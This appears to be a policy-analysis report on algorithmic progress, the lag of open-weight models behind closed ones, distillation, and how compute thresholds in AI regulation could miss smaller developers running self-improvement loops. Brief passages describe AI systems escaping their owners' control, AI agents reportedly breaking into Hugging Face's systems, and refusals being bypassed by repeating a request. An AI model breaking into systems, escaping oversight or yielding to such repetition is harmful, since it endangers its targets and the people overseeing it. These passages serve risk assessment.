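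Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published in 2023, introduced this measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or running it in a scaffold. Gains were typically between 5 and 30 on benchmarks that suited the technique. Applying a technique never took more than 10% of the original training compute and often took less than 0.1%, although some techniques required up to 100 times as much compute to run the model.

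That helps anyone who starts from a downloaded model. If a technique has a gain of 20 on a benchmark, adding it to gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would let the model match the benchmark score of a similar model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP without the technique. But current models already have many such techniques built in, so a small group can't expect to get the same gains again. A gain of 20 on one benchmark also doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks.

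Changes to the main training run may depend more on size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | What it does | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
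| Rotary embeddings | Tell the model how far apart words are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing data between parts of the model | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Looks at only some of the earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A team that had only the smaller model would have kept the first three methods and discarded the last two. Yet when the model roughly doubled in size, the first three lost about half of their combined gain, and the last two went from harmful to almost neutral. Developers now use multi-query attention in many large models, mainly because it makes them run much faster.

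Sanderson and colleagues call the first group compute-independent because it helped at both sizes, although its shrinking gain doesn't fit the name well. They call the second group compute-dependent. Neither method in that group beat the baseline in their experiments, and their evidence for large gains comes from other people's publications, including a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer. Josephson, who worked on the study, estimates from such figures that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

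### Gains that appear only at scale

The strongest evidence that size matters comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredth of that gain. The improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient when combined. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76 times.

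They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes a larger training run. The benefit of most later changes to the transformer did not grow with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023:

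| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| All the improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two rows account for about 10 of the nearly 12 doublings, or 88%. On this account, most of what looked like steady progress from many new algorithms came from two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had found little sign in its data on published models that algorithmic improvements became more valuable with scale.

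The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare a model with. A series of ever larger transformers that use many small expert networks appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs trained with the same compute, but when it is compared with ordinary transformers, its gain stays constant at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that there is good evidence that such effects are important.

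If future progress works the same way, a loop on fixed compute could find excellent algorithms and gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI system's capability depends on the smaller of two numbers, algorithm quality (A) and training compute (T). If both equal 1, capability is 1. Raising only A to 10 changes nothing, because T is still 1. Raising both to 10 gives a capability of 100. If AI worked this way, a small group with less compute could have the same algorithms as a leading developer and still fall far short of its results.

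Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. If those researchers, or an AI system, had to work with fixed compute, they might look for algorithms that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This reading is more hopeful for small developers and more worrying for regulators.

### How far the evidence on scale reaches

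Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the trends must be extrapolated to about 100,000 times more compute to reach the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues' study also leaves out training after the main run and ends in 2023. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with size would change the factor of 352 considerably, but the two scale-dependent changes remained the main source of gains when the researchers varied that rate by 25%.

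Even if the numbers are right, many groups today can run experiments at what this study calls "large scale". Sixteen H100s running at 35% of their peak speed can perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 27 days. A university-sized cluster is therefore enough to get nearly all of the transformer's advantage that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023. Researchers using such a cluster might still miss the next such method if its benefits appear only at 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

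Better data may be a way around the problem. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress it once attributed to algorithms came from filtering text more carefully and having models write training material. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data, and trained a model with each pairing, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They found that data mattered more than the recipe. Better data could help a small group at any scale, but nobody has shown that the benefits don't depend on scale. When a larger model writes the material, somebody has to train that model first.

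Epoch AI's essay concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but that the bottlenecks aren't strong enough to rule one out.

### Where past discoveries were made

A method that helps only in large models may still come from a small experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original experiments behind 36 innovations in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer, and about half needed no more FLOP than training GPT-2. Nine needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to test.

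The training runs in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, all on a single machine with eight chips. One modern chip could repeat them in 32 hours for about $95. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer is the discovery that has benefited most from scale, yet its inventors could already see its value in small experiments.

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. They leave out the failed attempts before it and most of the later tests that showed it worked in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Someone therefore has to test them at large scale to find out which ones work. Large developers can do this for a small group that publishes its ideas, but a group that works in secret has to do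 it alone.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used also grew about 2.5-fold each year. If this continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.4 million at $3 per chip-hour, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The actor with a thousandth of a leading developer's compute could manage that, but a group with one server could not. However, researchers who have plenty of compute use more than they need, so the trend reflects their habits more than the minimum a discovery requires.

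A group can learn something about large models by measuring how a method's gain changes with compute in small ones. Suppose a new method has a gain of only 0.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 1 at 10¹⁹, 2 at 10²⁰ and 32 at 10²⁴. A team that runs a single trial at 10¹⁸ FLOP will discard the method, but it would see the trend if it ran one trial at each of the three smallest sizes, for about $270 of chip time plus the cost of repeats to rule out luck.

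Extrapolating trends from small experiments can mislead even a leading laboratory, though. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used relatively small models to work out how developers should divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Later researchers found that the small sizes, along with two technical choices, had distorted the answer. Correcting it accounts for a factor of 3.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown (second row). The mistake made training less efficient but did not stop progress.

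### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare how much each team achieves. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that companies chose these amounts according to their own plans. Because the trial would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

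The survey could show whether managers feel short of compute, but it could hardly measure p. If a is 0.5, doubling labor raises output by 33% when p is −1 and by 41% when p is 0, and no manager can guess that precisely. A trial with a hundred times the labor would separate the possibilities much better:

| p | Output with twice the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
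| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 |

A company can test how much extra labor speeds up AI research by running a hundred times as many agents, which it couldn't do by hiring people. The trial would have to vary compute as well as labor. If a hundred copies of the same agent keep proposing the same ideas, their progress will level off however many chips they have, and the result will look like a compute bottleneck. Giving some of the teams more chips would show whether it is one, because extra compute helps only if compute was the limit.

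Testing whether discoveries carry over to larger models requires another kind of trial. Epoch AI suggests repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons with much more compute, and studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. A laboratory could also directly test how a small group would fare by letting one team of agents search for better training methods with trials of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and another with trials of up to 10²² FLOP. It would then use each team's best method in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's prices, each final run would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. If the first team's method did nearly as well as the second's, a shortage of chips would be a weak barrier to improving models.

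A test at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost a hundred times as much, so only a leading developer could run it. These developers probably already know much of the answer, since they learn whether a small-scale result holds each time they try it in a larger run. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how efficient their algorithms are at several scales, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents.

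## How long the largest developers stay ahead, and whether a later loop is still dangerous

A group that can't afford large experiments can wait for someone else to publish a better model. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The lag is longer for hacking skills, and longer still if we count models that companies have built but not released.

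### Measurements of the catch-up lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

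The lag of open-weight models grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. If the next such release comes two months later, the lag will average 94 days over that period. Figures taken on release day therefore understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This was slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

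Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can handle to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The task length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued.

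Forecasts of this kind can fail badly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a falling trend on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on a day when Raschka later measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the projection because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

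The lag may instead rise and fall in cycles. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when one company jumped ahead with a new method. They used different benchmarks for each era because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between strong models. In each later era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that had started the era. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the next jump could open a wide gap again.

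Computer security matters most for misuse, and open-weight models lag further behind in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

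| Measured by | What the models did | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks | 3 months | December 3, 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General benchmarks | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) | Mid-2026 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

All these figures compare released models, so they understate how far ahead the leading developers are. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an equally capable open-weight model appears three months after the release, anyone who relies on open-weight models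 is six months behind the company's own researchers.

The measured lag also depends on business decisions. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow even though those developers would be as capable as before.

### How developers with a tenth of the compute keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with so much less compute could stay within a few months of the leaders.

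Developers with less compute could try to invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes them toward risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. But Epoch AI doubts that they can out-invent richer rivals, who can test more ideas and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first models that reason step by step.

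Copying a method is easier than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their work.

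Followers gain most from distillation, in which they train on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into much smaller models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
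| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at easier mathematics but scored less than half as high as R1 on the science questions. A model that takes little compute to run can therefore keep a narrow skill, though broad ability declines as the model gets smaller.

Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to:

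training compute = 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (4 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An eight-chip server running at 35% of its peak speed would finish in about three days and cost roughly $1,800. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the training text would cost another $4,000. A university group can afford many such runs.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold compute disadvantage in broad ability, but probably not a tenfold one. Followers usually also need to train by trial and error, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model internal or selling it only to chosen customers. It can also run more copies of the best AI researchers than anyone else, which could widen the gap even if everyone's share of the chips stayed the same.

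### How fast a compute threshold ages

Followers also benefit as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. The time until a given ability needs only a fraction of today's compute is:

months = 12 × log(reduction in compute) ÷ log(yearly gain)

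If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction in the compute needed takes 12 × 1 ÷ 0.778, or about 15 months. The table shows how long it would take until an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only the amount at the head of each column.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 31 months | 46 months |
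| Tenfold | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53's threshold, will fall below AB 1's threshold of 10²⁵ in early 2028 and below the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in mid-2029. Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore keeps such a model covered for about 15 months longer. By late 2030 the model will need only 10²³ FLOP, which a university-sized cluster of sixteen H100s could supply in seven months.

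Small actors may have to wait longer than this, because some improvements help little or not at all in small training runs, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Part of the gain may also come from methods that the leaders keep secret, which a small group would have to rediscover with few chips.

Distillation shortens the lead, because it lets a follower skip some of the training that the leader had to do. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched its score on Epoch AI's index with about 4 × 10²⁴, an eighth as much. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed would fall by only about a third in three months. One pair of models is weak evidence about the usual rate, and Claude may have had strengths that the index misses. Still,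 a particular follower may catch up much sooner than regulators would expect from the average rate.

### What Anthropic's figure means for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

机器之心 reports that Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had needed far less. He said people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

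Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as a burden on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, which would put those models near 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

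The strongest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN's note on Anthropic's figure, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that newer methods make training about three times as efficient as when Anthropic trained Fable 5. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, someone with those methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

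ARI justifies its threshold by saying that only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That may well be true, but some leading models now come from smaller runs. Suppose a new company used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as good as one of these Claude models. The run would cost $60 million to $280 million by Denain and Wu's formula, so the company would hardly be small, yet neither SB 53 nor ARI's blueprint would cover it.

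Anthropic's figure covers only the training of released models, not the experiments through which the company learned to train them so cheaply. Research takes up most of Anthropic's compute. A newcomer would have to pay for that research too, or learn the methods from publications, former employees or theft. Secrecy about methods therefore protects a lead more than the cost of a training run does.

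According to another reply to backslashN, if leading models need less compute than people thought, a secret project is easier to hide, and a pause under an international agreement can't safely last as long.

### A loop that starts later and runs slower

A follower's loop starts from a weaker model and has fewer chips. In both the formula Tadepalli uses and the economists' formula for research, a follower with a tenth of the leader's labor and a tenth of its research compute progresses at a tenth of the leader's speed. During a four-month lag, its own loop adds as much progress as the leader makes in 12 days. A group with a thousandth of both adds as much as the leader makes in about three hours. Both formulas understate small groups' progress, since a large company's agents often repeat one another's work, but even ten times as much progress would be modest. For general ability, a small group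 gains far more from downloading the next model than from running its own loop.

If the danger is that one developer gains a decisive lead, a developer that follows later matters little while the leader keeps improving its models. The lead in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. Open-weight models trail the leaders by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or four months, so the leaders gain about 2 points a month. If the leaders doubled their pace and open-weight models still arrived four months later, the gap would be 16 points.

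If a leader sells its newest model, a follower could use that model to build the next one without paying for the earlier generations, and so overtake the leader. The leader can prevent this by keeping the model for its own researchers, as a company that expected to win such a race presumably would. Theft of the model's weights is harder to prevent and would wipe out much of the lead at once.

A later loop still poses the other dangers. A system that escapes its owner's control can do the same things whether or not another company built a stronger one four months earlier. A slow loop leaves more time to notice trouble, but only if someone is monitoring it, and under rules that cover only the frontier, inspectors would be elsewhere.

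A delay can give everyone else time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining weak points in important software every two months. After a four-month lag a quarter would remain, and after seven months about 9%. In practice the pace varies, and a large software company may install a repair within hours while a hospital may need a year. Some harms can't be prevented by repairs made in advance.

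People disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders enough to offset the help they give attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

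The later models are also cheaper and easier to misuse. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. AISI got past refusals simply by repeating a request a few times.

The lag of four to seven months may not last. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models, but probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

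### What happens when the leaders slow down

So far the leading developers have kept improving their models. If a rule stops them, followers can close the gap, but they will also run out of stronger models to learn from. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones too.

How much it slows them depends on how much of their progress is their own. Suppose followers are four months behind, and a dangerous ability lies twelve months of ordinary progress beyond the leaders' present level. With no rule, the leaders reach it in month 12 and the followers in month 16. Now suppose the leaders stop for good. The followers keep copying at their usual pace and draw level in month 4. After that they have only their own discoveries:

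arrival = 4 + 12 ÷ (share of their usual pace that followers can keep up alone)

| Share of their pace that followers can keep up alone | Month in which they reach the ability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 80% | 19 |

In every row the ability arrives later than it would have without the rule, even for the followers. At 20% the rule delays it by more than four years. At 80% the delay is only seven months compared with the leaders' arrival in month 12, and the first developer to gain it will be one that the rule doesn't cover.

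Epoch AI's doubts about followers' inventions suggest that these account for a small share of followers' progress. But MiniMax and Z.ai already spend much more on research than on final training runs, so they are doing more than copying. The share would rise if AI agents became good at finding new methods, and a follower with a working self-improvement loop might hardly need to copy anyone. Pausing only the leaders would therefore protect less once such loops work.

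A temporary pause has a smaller effect on who is ahead. After a year, followers that can sustain 20% of their usual pace on their own would be ahead by less than two months of ordinary progress. Followers that can sustain 80% would be more than six months ahead, and the former leaders would have to catch up with developers that nobody had been inspecting.

### Three developers outside the rules

A hobbyist with one gaming card can't train a competitive model. At 35% of the speed of Byrnes's card, even a run of 10²² FLOP would take about 11 years. The hobbyist can rewrite the scaffold around a downloaded or rented model. At AISI's prices, $1,000 pays for about 840 attempts at the simulated network with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hobbyist couldn't gain a decisive lead, and an agent that escaped from a single card would have little hardware to run on unless it broke into other computers.

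The realistic danger in the hobbyist's case is misuse, and it comes mostly from whoever publishes the model. The loop adds only a little skill. Testing a model before its weights are released would achieve much more than inspecting thousands of hobbyists. But a compute threshold can easily miss the publisher too. By Epoch AI's estimates, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half of AB 1's threshold or less.

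A start-up that spends $20 million a year on compute can rent about 760 chips at $3 per chip-hour. It could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in six weeks, but 10²⁵ FLOP would take 14 months, so it would probably stay below every threshold in the Californian and federal proposals. At a sixfold yearly gain, a six-week run in mid-2029 would produce a model roughly as good as the best that 10²⁶ FLOP can train today. By then, better models would have been free to download for more than two years, if developers were still publishing them.

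The start-up is more worrying if it concentrates on one skill. It could use 76 of its chips to run about 760 agents and the rest to train a downloaded model to break into practice networks, with a program scoring every attempt. It might get well ahead of the published models at that skill, and perhaps ahead of closed models whose developers hold such skills back. It could also lose control of a system that had far more hardware than the hobbyist's. Either could happen without the start-up catching up with a leading developer in general ability.

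The last case is a developer with 100,000 chips, a tenth of the million assumed for a leading company. It spends about $2.6 billion a year on them and limits every training run to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size takes a month on the whole cluster. If its methods were as good as Anthropic's, its models could equal most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the developer would still fall outside SB 53 and ARI's blueprint. It could run 100,000 AI researchers on a tenth of its chips.

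While the leaders continue their own self-improvement, this developer's loop runs at about a tenth of their speed, and it stays close mainly by copying them. If the leaders had to pause, it could take the lead. A 10% cap on self-improvement could have nearly the same effect, because a company with a million chips could use only 100,000 of them for that work, as many as this developer has in total. So this developer could plausibly cause any of the three dangers, including a decisive lead.

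AB 1 would cover this developer today, because its training runs are above 10²⁵ FLOP and it spends far more than $100 million a year on research. But AB 1 applies its spending test only to developers that already meet the compute test. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then about 15 months from now this developer could train equally good models with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold hadn't changed by then, the bill would no longer cover the developer, however much it spent.
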